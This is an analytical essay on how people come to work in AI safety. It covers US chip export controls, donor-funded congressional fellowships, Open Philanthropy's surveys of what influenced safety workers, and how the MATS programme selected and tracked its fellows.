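A government that wants to slow another country's progress in AI has to find something it can control. Building an advanced model takes algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power. The first three are hard to control because researchers publish many of their algorithms, data is easy to copy, and people can move abroad. Computing power is easier to control because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, physical objects that officials can count and very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off most of the supply.

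People can favour chip controls for different reasons without settling who is right. A defence official may want to keep China's army from getting better AI. Someone worried about extinction may hope to slow a dangerous AI race, or to make it possible one day to check that countries are keeping an agreement.

CSET published an influential paper on AI chips in 2020. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It already had the legal power to do this, mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a law about AI. An AI researcher could easily have overlooked that power, since the act is about trade.

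The officials then had to define an advanced chip. They did so with two conditions, and a chip had to meet both. Its processing score had to be at least 4,800, where

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but was legal because its connection ran at 400. A year later the department dropped the connection requirement, so the A800's score was enough for the rule to cover it.

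An engineer could have told the department which features of a chip matter for training, but the department also needed people who could predict how a company would design around the definition. Diplomats had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of their own equipment, because Chinese manufacturers could otherwise have bought it there. Investigators have to trace chips sold through third countries. CSET's researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards for AI-related defence work to find out which companies were supplying China's military. CSET says the results informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

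It is hard to tell how much AI safety contributed to the policy. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET and by then ran the RAND Corporation, told staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls. But the United States had restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips before 2022. National-security officials might have introduced similar controls even if nobody had worried about misaligned AI.

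Experts also disagree about whether the controls help. Hanna Dohmen of CSET told CNBC in November 2025 that China still lagged well behind in chipmaking because of restrictions on equipment. Critics reply that the controls give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Someone who mainly fears a race may see both good and harm in the controls, because they slow one competitor but also show both countries that they are competing. Dafoe had thought misalignment much more likely if countries raced.

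The controls have also proved easy to weaken. The German Marshall Fund wrote that the 2025 trade war gave way to a retreat on key American chip controls. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out.

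### One donor's money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017.

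Horizon denied carrying anyone's priorities into government. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions and that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Some fellows had audited AI tools for equity or studied technology infrastructure in Africa. Horizon would refuse money from a donor who seemed to want a particular policy. Zwetsloot said some fellows from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers.

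This is a good answer to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows instructions, but it is less convincing about selection. People who already worry about advanced AI are more likely to hear of such a fellowship and want it, so a donor who shares their worry can get more of them into government without telling them what to do. A fair test would compare offices that took a fellow with similar offices that applied for one but didn't get one. None of the coverage included such a comparison.

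The claim that the fellows served the AI companies looks weaker, because Blumenthal was proposing to license AI, which would have restricted those companies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made nearly the opposite criticism, objecting that Horizon's fellows had worked on export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales. One fellow had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the bureau that enforces them. Banks had also hosted a fellow, though his office would not say whether the fellow had helped with the GAIN AI Act. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against the idea of an AI apocalypse.

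Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to the tax records in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. About 39% came from its largest known donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Another 47% came through two organisations that pass on gifts from other people, so the public cannot easily find out who gave it.

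Some effective altruists thought the coverage raised a fair question about their own funders. One reader of the Politico article pointed to a campaigner's complaint that many EA institutions would not fund public calls to pause AI for fear of losing influence with AI companies.

By 2026 the fellowships were taking care to recruit from both parties. GovAI describes its Washington programme as bipartisan, and the Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That makes it harder to accuse the fellowships of partisanship, but members of both parties can share a donor's view of which risks matter.

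### What policy work is worth

People who work on AI safety disagree widely about how much policy work is worth. In 2024 a blogger asked readers with experience in alignment to compare the value of different achievements with that of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme. Of the 61 who replied, 50 gave usable answers. The median respondent considered one such researcher as valuable as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, a figure the blogger rounded down to $100,000.

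Respondents put a value of about $8.1 million on a hypothetical improvement in American AI policy, in which the centre of the range of likely policies moved from the 50th percentile of good outcomes to the 55th. That equals 81 researchers at the rounded price. They placed about the same value on 13 academics working on technical AI safety, or on between 32 and 33 good explanatory videos.

A commenter with a declared bias towards policy found this absurdly low, because the American government can make binding rules for all the leading labs, controls much of the important hardware and spends about $6 trillion a year. Another mostly agreed but gave a possible defence of the figure. The best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy that much. A third asked for evidence that the think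 tanks were influential.

Some of the disagreement came from the question itself. One commenter saw little difference between outcomes at the 50th and 55th percentiles and would rather have had the videos. Someone may think policy is the most important thing in the world and still put little value on a small improvement in the middle of the range, if they think that ordinary policies all lead to roughly the same result and only an exceptional one would prevent a catastrophe.

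Separating respondents by policy and technical experience hardly changed the answers, so technical researchers were not just voting for themselves. But all the respondents read the same blog and had a background in alignment, and few would have been career civil servants. Another commenter pointed out that the survey's policy workers were either badly underqualified or so senior that hardly anyone could match them. This commenter would have traded more than ten of the junior ones for one person with no special connections who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates.

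## Which influences do safety workers themselves credit?

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy asked 217 people, most of them working to protect the long-term future or hoping to, what had led them there and what had helped them do more good. It ran the survey to help it decide which recruiting projects to fund. Claire Zabel managed the project, and *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, a series of posts by her colleague Eli Rose (2021), reports the results.

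### Who took part

The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. To illustrate the threshold, it said a person qualified if the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person, hypothetically, from being magically barred from the field. The foundation also wanted people it had first noticed since mid-2017, because it cared most about what recruiters were doing at the time of the survey.

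It invited 242 people, so about 90% answered. That is a high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, although each respondent received $200 or gave it to charity.

The respondents were an unusual group. Rose reports that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. Some worked on the risk of engineered pandemics or on growing effective altruism rather than on AI, and many were young and had not settled on a field. The main results combine all these groups.

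More important for comparing pathways, respondents had to know the ideas of effective altruism or a related movement fairly well, or be close to somebody in the community, so that a long list of questions about their lives would not seem strange. A machine-learning researcher who learned about safety from a supervisor and never met an effective altruist was unlikely to receive an invitation, as was a civil servant who came to AI through export controls. The survey therefore can't show how many people entered through machine learning or policy. It also provides very little information about people who looked into this kind of work and then left.

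Open Philanthropy expected some respondents to do far more good than others, so it gave each respondent a weight. One person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. An adviser proposed weights for all 217 respondents, other advisers changed the ones they disagreed with, and the foundation averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had time to do something impressive.

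The foundation admitted that the weights were very rough guesses. It repeated the analysis without anyone whose weight was 25 or less, about 30% of respondents, and the main results hardly changed. But that check removed only the respondents with the smallest weights, and a mistake in one of the few very large weights would have mattered more.

### Four measures of influence

The questionnaire began with open-ended questions. Respondents thought back to their teens and listed whatever had made them likely to do more good than, say, a sibling or classmate of similar ability. They then picked the four most important. Open Philanthropy first measured each influence by its share of the 867 top picks, and then by the percentage of people who mentioned it anywhere in this part of the survey.

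Next, respondents saw a list of 34 influences connected with effective altruism or rationality. The list included organisations, written works, local groups and online forums. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and the foundation turned the ratings into "impact points":

| Answer | Helped | Hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately (no qualifier) | 3 | −3 |
| A lot | 10 | −10 |

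People could choose more than one answer, in which case the foundation took the average. Someone who answered both "slightly hindered" (−1) and "helped" (+3) contributed

(−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point

A respondent who reported mixed effects can give an influence the same score as someone who answered only "slightly helped", so the total doesn't separate influences with mixed effects from those that barely mattered. In the weighted version, a respondent with a weight of 50 would contribute 50 points instead of one. An influence's result is its share of all the points.

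Choosing values other than 1, 3 and 10 can change the order. Suppose five people say a book helped them a lot and 40 say a website helped them slightly. The book gets 50 points and the website gets 40. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the book would get 15 points and the website would still get 40.

For the fourth measure, respondents named the three influences on the list that had helped them most.

Showing respondents the list changed the rankings. On the weighted measures from the open questions, local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, but they fell to fourth or seventh once respondents had seen the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it was on the list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to name it unprompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, because respondents may have been thanking it for funding other things on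 the list and because they knew it could see who had said what.

Rose looked closely at 50 of the responses. About a fifth of these respondents had named one influence among the most important in their lives, then put a different one above it after seeing the list. The list may have reminded some of them of influences they had forgotten. Others may have answered an easier question, such as which organisation they liked best. Rose couldn't tell which kind of question produced more accurate answers and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

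### What people credited

Rose lists a few influences that did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Singer is a moral philosopher whose arguments for helping distant strangers inspired many effective altruists. The writings of each of these three men seem to have mattered as much as some organisations.

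OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong were in a second tier, as strong as the first group on some measures but weaker on others. OpenAI did much better when the foundation weighted the answers, because its employees tended to get high weights and tended to say their employer had helped them do good. Working there may well have made them more useful, but it doesn't explain why they became interested in AI safety. All four measures count both what brought people into the field and what helped them once they were there.

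The tiers probably understate the rationalist pathway, because they divide it among several entries. The survey counted Yudkowsky's essays, LessWrong before 2017 and LessWrong after 2017 as three separate influences. When someone credited a workshop that CFAR and MIRI had run together, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to each, as Anna Salamon had recommended. A person who read Yudkowsky's essays, joined discussions on LessWrong and then went to one of those workshops could therefore spread the credit over four or five entries, while someone who had used 80,000 Hours' articles and job board would give it all to one.

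Among the 34 influences, organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, written works 20 to 30%, and groups and forums 10 to 20%. On the first measure, people could also name individuals they had dealt with directly, such as a friend or an adviser. The credit on that measure was roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for these individuals, 15% for written works and 10% for groups.

Those four figures cover only the roughly 38% of the 867 answers that named a particular person, organisation, work or group. The rest included a supportive family, an open mind, and "the EA community" in general. Organisations made up about 15% of all answers (40% of 38%), and particular people about 12%. Rose estimates that a little under half of all answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas. Recruiters can't change someone's family or natural curiosity, though these may decide who responds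 to recruiting.

Groups came last among the four categories, partly because the organisations category combined the credit given to many organisations. As a single entry, groups appeared in people's top four more often than anything else on the list. Rose counted 66 groups. University groups received 64% of the unweighted impact points given to groups (76% weighted), and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44% (53% weighted).

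These four universities had some of the oldest groups, which had more time to influence people. Quite a few respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited. Some of them said that organising a group deepened their interest, and it may have, but students who start a group are usually already interested in its subject.

Before the survey, the foundation had thought that a few recruiting projects might be more than 100 times as influential as others. The best scored about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total. The scores don't account for size or cost, so this result alone doesn't justify spreading money fairly widely. A blog that one person writes in the evenings could be a much better use of money than an organisation with the same score and 30 staff.

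### Mixed feelings about rationalist influences

Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. Respondents were more likely to say that they felt negatively about these and that these had hindered them. Some of the ten still had a high net score, and some were popular. The influence with the worst rating was outside the rationalist group, and only 17% of those with an opinion felt positively about it.

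Open Philanthropy compared feelings by calculating what share of the non-neutral answers were positive. If 20 people liked a website, five disliked it and 30 were neutral, the website scored 80%. The score doesn't reflect how strongly people felt or how many were neutral. The number of neutral answers matters because some people seem to have chosen "neutral" for things they had never used.

An influence can divide opinion and still recruit well. If ten people say a book helped them a lot and five say it hindered them, it earns 100 − 15 = 85 points, more than a book that helped 25 people moderately. Reports of outright harm were rare, making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. But people whom rationalist writing had put off altogether were unlikely to be among the 217 respondents, so the survey can show that some of those who stayed had reservations, but not how many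 people left or never came. The same problem affects every influence on the list.

### First encounters

Rose also read each person's account of how they had first come across effective altruism, rationality or Bostrom's ideas about existential risk. Open Philanthropy found that someone the respondent knew had played a part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). The share was about ten percentage points lower when counting only cases where that person was central to the story. If a friend had mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in passing, and the respondent had loved it and gone on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel.

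No individual had introduced more than two of the respondents, so personal contact seems to have worked through many ordinary friendships rather than a few gifted recruiters. Such friendships are hard for a foundation to fund, except by paying for places where people might meet.

Thirteen people described finding two of the communities independently. For example, some had come across both LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell and only later learned the two were connected. Rose hadn't asked about this, so the true number is probably higher. These people look like a clear case of the selection effect, because someone who finds two such communities separately was probably already looking for that sort of thing and might well have found a third if neither had existed.

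The median respondent was 20 at this first encounter, and 27% were 18 or younger. When Open Philanthropy asked what age would have been best, the average answer was 16. Many wished they had known about these ideas before choosing what to study. Rose took this as some evidence for recruiting in schools, but warned that people may remember their teenage selves as more sympathetic than they were. Respondents disagreed about how to reach others like themselves, and no single method stood out.

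The median year of first contact was 2015. Most people then took about two to four years to become prominent enough for an adviser to suggest them, and Rose thought most of the influence in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. Anything that became important later had little chance to appear. For instance, only about 2% of respondents had first heard of these ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the broader EA Survey of the same year, which included more newcomers. Podcasts had brought in a wave of people during 2020 itself.

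### Eleven researchers' stories

The order of events in someone's life can reveal whether an influence changed their direction or only fit the one they already had, but percentages don't show that order. A smaller study, *How to become an AI safety researcher*, is better for seeing it. An interviewer working on a project at Nonlinear, an organisation connected with effective altruism, talked to eleven people about their careers.

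They were not a random sample. All of them had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and all were at least familiar with effective altruism or rationality. Three named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours.

Alex Turner's story fits the case for direct argument. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in 2016 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, when he was already doing a doctorate in AI. Bostrom's book convinced him that safety was a big problem. He taught himself a lot of mathematics from MIRI's reading guide, then changed his research topic and his supervisor.

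John Wentworth knew about rationality and AI safety at college but paid them little attention. During five years as a data scientist, he became fascinated by what it means for something to be an agent, at first without connecting the question to AI. In 2018 MIRI's researchers published a series on the same subject that looked similar to his own work, and he attended their summer programme that year.

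Others took routes closer to the machine-learning pathway. Ethan Perez was good at mathematics and wanted to use it for something worthwhile, and 80,000 Hours suggested machine-learning research. He enjoyed his first project and began a doctorate, during which he gradually moved towards safety. *AI Safety via Debate* was one influence. It proposes a technique in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Ondrej Bajgar read about AI on the blog Wait But Why, learned machine learning and got a job at IBM. He became worried at the big AI conferences, where the field seemed to be moving quickly without anyone paying attention to the long-term effects.

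Vael Gates, who later interviewed researchers about their views on AI risk, started with a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley. An interest in computer models of thinking led Gates to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and through it to effective altruism, rationality and AI safety. This reverses the usual story, in which those communities lead people to academic research centres.

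Dan Hendrycks chose AI over a career in finance after a suggestion in his first year at college from Bastian Stern. Stern later joined Open Philanthropy and checked the data for its 2020 survey.

Most of the eleven had done a doctorate or were doing one, but three had dropped out. By contrast, a commenter from Anthropic said that none of the company's technical staff had a doctorate in machine learning when the commenter checked, though it had since hired two people who did. The commenter thought Anthropic was unusual but also part of a shift in the field towards experimental work. Eleven people from the same few communities can illustrate how someone enters the field, but they can't show which kind of story is typical.

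### The 2023 survey

The foundation repeated its survey in 2023, before it became Coefficient Giving. Some of the results appeared in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), in which one of its grantmakers urged people to take jobs in recruiting and training. The 329 respondents again included people working on other catastrophic risks. These are the things they most often put in their top four, without prompting, along with a few of the less common ones:

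| Influence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

These are percentages of people, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of credit from 2020. But the same names recur, and rationalist influences are again spread over several rows. Yudkowsky, Lightcone and Alexander were mentioned 61 times in total. If nobody mentioned more than one of them, they influenced 19% of respondents, nearly as many as 80,000 Hours. If many people did, the figure could be as low as 11%.

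The grantmaker's main point was that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this result as evidence that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting. The survey gives only modest support for that claim, though it may be true. As in the EA Survey, some respondents came through the recruiting organisations themselves, which makes those organisations look more important. Respondents also knew who was asking, and 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer.

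People can also sincerely credit a programme that only saved them time. Two people working on AI risk described this in accounts the grantmaker collected. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that arguing about AI safety with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell thought he would probably have found his way into AI governance without his grant and fellowship, but that they made him useful much faster. Six months may matter a great deal if advanced AI is close, and one early step can lead to others, as it did for Brewer. But it is still much less than a whole career, and a simple tally of the influences people named would count both equally.

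In other accounts, a group influenced someone who already accepted much of the argument. Max Nadeau had decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that making it go well was important, but he had no idea anyone was working on this until he met people at Harvard who were. Adam Kaufman had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but had assumed he wouldn't live to see it. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, made most of his close friends there, and became more worried as language models improved. Neither needed a course in reasoning or a first warning about AI, though Kaufman did need to change his mind about when superintelligence would arrive.

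Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He spent the next several years studying subjects that would prepare him for AI safety, and began research on the side in 2022 with a personal grant. He said the money removed his doubts about whether the work was financially responsible. In a survey, he could correctly credit the book, the grant or the people who encouraged him.

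Neel Nanda's account is even harder to assign to one pathway. He read Yudkowsky's novel at 14, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. He later attended a summer camp connected with the rationalist community and made friends through the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop waiting until he was certain, and put him in touch with people doing the work. After three internships he joined Anthropic, where he found that interpretability suited him, and from then on he was fairly sure to stay. The grantmaker chose these accounts because the people in them had been successful, so we can't tell from them how often a novel or a phone call has such an effect.

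The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. The grantmaker has the impression that many more people used to enter the field through effective altruism, and that newcomers are now more likely to encounter AI safety directly. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who have entered since then.

Some recent interviews describe newcomers who already had careers. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, consulting and technology called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. The typical respondent of 2020, by contrast, had first heard of these ideas at 20, before starting a career.

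## Whom do today's training programmes select?

Courses and fellowships now bring together people from all four pathways. Someone who grew up reading Yudkowsky's essays, a doctoral student in machine learning and a former civil servant may all apply to the same programme, and the people who assess their applications have a good deal of influence over who joins the field.

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses for people curious about AI safety. AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018, lets newcomers try out a research project in a team. ARENA teaches groups of about 30 people the engineering skills for experiments on AI models. MATS takes people ready to do research and gives them a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. Some people go through several of these programmes. One MATS alumnus wished they had attended a year later, because they had since learned more machine learning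 at ARENA.

These programmes are now large compared with the field. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026 alone. McAleese's count for the whole field in September 2025 was about 1,100. Some graduates will have attended more than one programme and others will leave, but there can't be safety jobs for all of them unless the field grows very quickly.

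MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has more money than the other programmes and publishes a lot of data. For autumn 2026 it offered fellows $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel, far more than the Singularity Institute offered its visiting fellows in 2009.

MATS has also become much harder to get into. Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, said that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is about 7% if one counts only applicants who finished every stage. These figures come from the discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

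### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

MATS (2026), an analysis dated 10 May 2026, examines how MATS selected that summer's fellows. It has no named author, but it almost certainly came from inside MATS. It uses internal application records and refers to a colleague as Sanyu, and the MATS staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* lists Rajakumar as the manager who runs the application process. An AI assistant probably did much of the work, because the notes mention saving things to "project memory". Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

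According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. A language model then scored these applicants against a set of criteria, and 804 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors or research groups. The mentors put 189 of them on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

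The applicants' referees give a rough idea of where people came from. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 772 applicants named a referee in academic AI research, 444 in another academic science, 324 in the AI industry, 250 at an AI safety organisation and 147 in government or a policy organisation. Applicants could name two referees, so these groups overlap. Academic AI is easily the largest group, which Open Philanthropy's surveys could not have shown. But a student who became worried about AI through an effective altruism group might still name a computer science professor.

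MATS scored people who applied to do empirical research with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matched the work they had applied for, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Here are two invented applicants, a mathematician from a distant field and a machine-learning engineer with directly relevant experience, with marks out of ten:

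| | Mathematician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 9 | 6 |
| Relevance (multiplier) | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 5 |
| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |

The mathematician gets 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 10 = 4.2 for technical execution, and the engineer gets 7.9. Their total scores are

mathematician: 0.50 × 9 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 4.2 + 0.15 × 7 = 5.2

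engineer: 0.50 × 6 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 7.9 + 0.15 × 7 = 6.8

Without the relevance multiplier, the mathematician would score 7.0 and come out ahead. Brilliance at mathematics adds little to the score because mathematics makes up only 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20), compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering.

MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would have best predicted the mentors' choices among 480 applicants who reached the final stage. These were 57% for research skills (adjusted for relevance), 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. With those weights, the invented mathematician scores 6.3 and the engineer 6.1.

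The case for changing the formula is still weak. For a randomly chosen pair of applicants, one whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the new weights give the ranked applicant the higher score 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the old weights. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the 480 applicants had also already passed a cut that rewarded machine-learning engineering, so that skill may have mattered more in the whole pool than among those who passed.

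The mathematician could also apply to MATS's separate theory track, because people could choose more than one track. Of the 687 people who chose theory, 36 (5.2%) received an offer, compared with 107 of the 1,683 (6.4%) who chose empirical research and 17 of the 445 (3.8%) who chose policy and strategy. Someone who chose both theory and empirical research counts in both groups, whichever kind of work they were offered. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that analytical communication replaced technical execution for policy applicants.

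Mentors also differed in what they wanted. The table in MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows that interpretability mentors strongly favoured mathematics, while those who worked on ways of overseeing and controlling AI systems preferred software engineers with good soft skills. A single score for all mentors was therefore bound to underrate some mentors' ideal applicants.

### Views, connections and luck

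MATS measured what applicants believed as well as what they could do. It asked them to put a set of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% in the worst-matching fifth. The score distinguished ranked from unranked applicants almost as well among those who reached the final stage of the empirical track, although MATS suggests that it mattered mainly in the early stages.

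An applicant with a high match may share the field's priorities or may only know what they are. Either way, MATS was mostly choosing people who already understood the direct argument well enough to give the expected answer. A good engineer who came for the technical problems and thought the risks lay elsewhere was less likely to be selected, although the figures don't establish that those opinions were the reason.

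Mentors also ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Those who try again may be more committed, or they may have learned what MATS wants between applications. Taking part in more kinds of AI safety activity made hardly any difference.

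MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women made up 31% of the 2026 applicants whose gender was recorded, up from 24% three programmes earlier. Mentors approved 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Choosing good fellows from their applications is very hard. In three successive programmes, MATS found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. Part of the reason may be that people with poor coding scores rarely got in, so the fellows' scores didn't vary much. But MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also combined all the information from the applications, and this explained only between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the programme. Some of even that is luck, because each calculation included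 only about 60 fellows.

### What became of the fellows

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research, which can be funded by a secure grant or a few months of savings. Only one respondent in the main results was working on making AI more capable, though two others doing so replied too late to be counted.

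The alumni who didn't reply could change this result a lot. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total, and 78% of the 72 respondents is 56 people. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, because people also ignore surveys when they are busy with a good job. In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety or security.

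Of the 2024 respondents with publications to report, 78% said that their work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Separately, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People that keen might have found another way into the field, although being willing to work unpaid doesn't mean they could have found a mentor.

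A few were less happy. One had probably become a technical researcher because of MATS and wasn't sure this was a good thing. Another came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 responses from people who chose to take part, and it warns that they were disproportionately engaged and successful. These were the ways in which respondents most often said MATS had helped them:

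| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills are the most common answer in the table. According to the written summary beneath it, connections and a stronger CV dominate and fewer people mentioned skills, which is wrong. But the next three answers, chosen 75 times in total, are all about being known and trusted. A programme can help someone's career a great deal by making them known and trusted, without making them better at research.

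### The dispute over growth

Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Applications from would-be fellows were growing 80% a year, but the number of researchers MATS brought into the field was growing only 25% a year. At that rate, that number would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd didn't think growth had to lower standards, because grantmakers and later-stage programmes could turn weaker candidates away.

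Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought that some of the people the field attracts and then rejects stay around it. They may feel that they deserve its jobs and grants, learn what the selectors are looking for, and press them to relax their criteria. Each measure of talent then becomes less reliable, because more people are trying to look good on it. He thought the same pressure had lowered admission standards and inflated grades at elite universities.

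Kidd replied that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished and said, "Something terrible must be going on in your mechanisms for evaluating people". He thought it obvious that the typical participant had been getting worse. By the end of a recent programme, he said, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought that was false, and cited the falling acceptance rate along with better coding scores, mentor ratings and jobs.

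The acceptance rate can't settle this. A programme might have 100 places and 300 applicants, all of whom care mainly about preventing a catastrophe, and so accept 33%. If the work becomes well paid and prestigious a few years later, another 2,000 people might apply who mainly want a good career, and the programme would then accept 4.3%. If it selects only for technical skill, and the two groups are equally skilled, about 13 of its 100 fellows would care mainly about preventing a catastrophe. The fellows as a whole would probably be better at coding than any earlier cohort. Both Kidd and Habryka could cite this programme as support for their views.

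MATS's later figures give neither of them much support. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors' average rating of fellows was 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in four successive programmes. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose unevenly from 22% to 40%. The mentors also changed, and Kidd agreed with Habryka that more and more of them cared mainly about whether a fellow could carry out research, which pleased Kidd.

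The ratings include a mark for commitment to the mission, which sounds like what Habryka was asking about. But according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors who thought highly of a fellow's skills tended to give high marks for everything else too. The ratings therefore can't show whether fellows had become more skilled but less committed.

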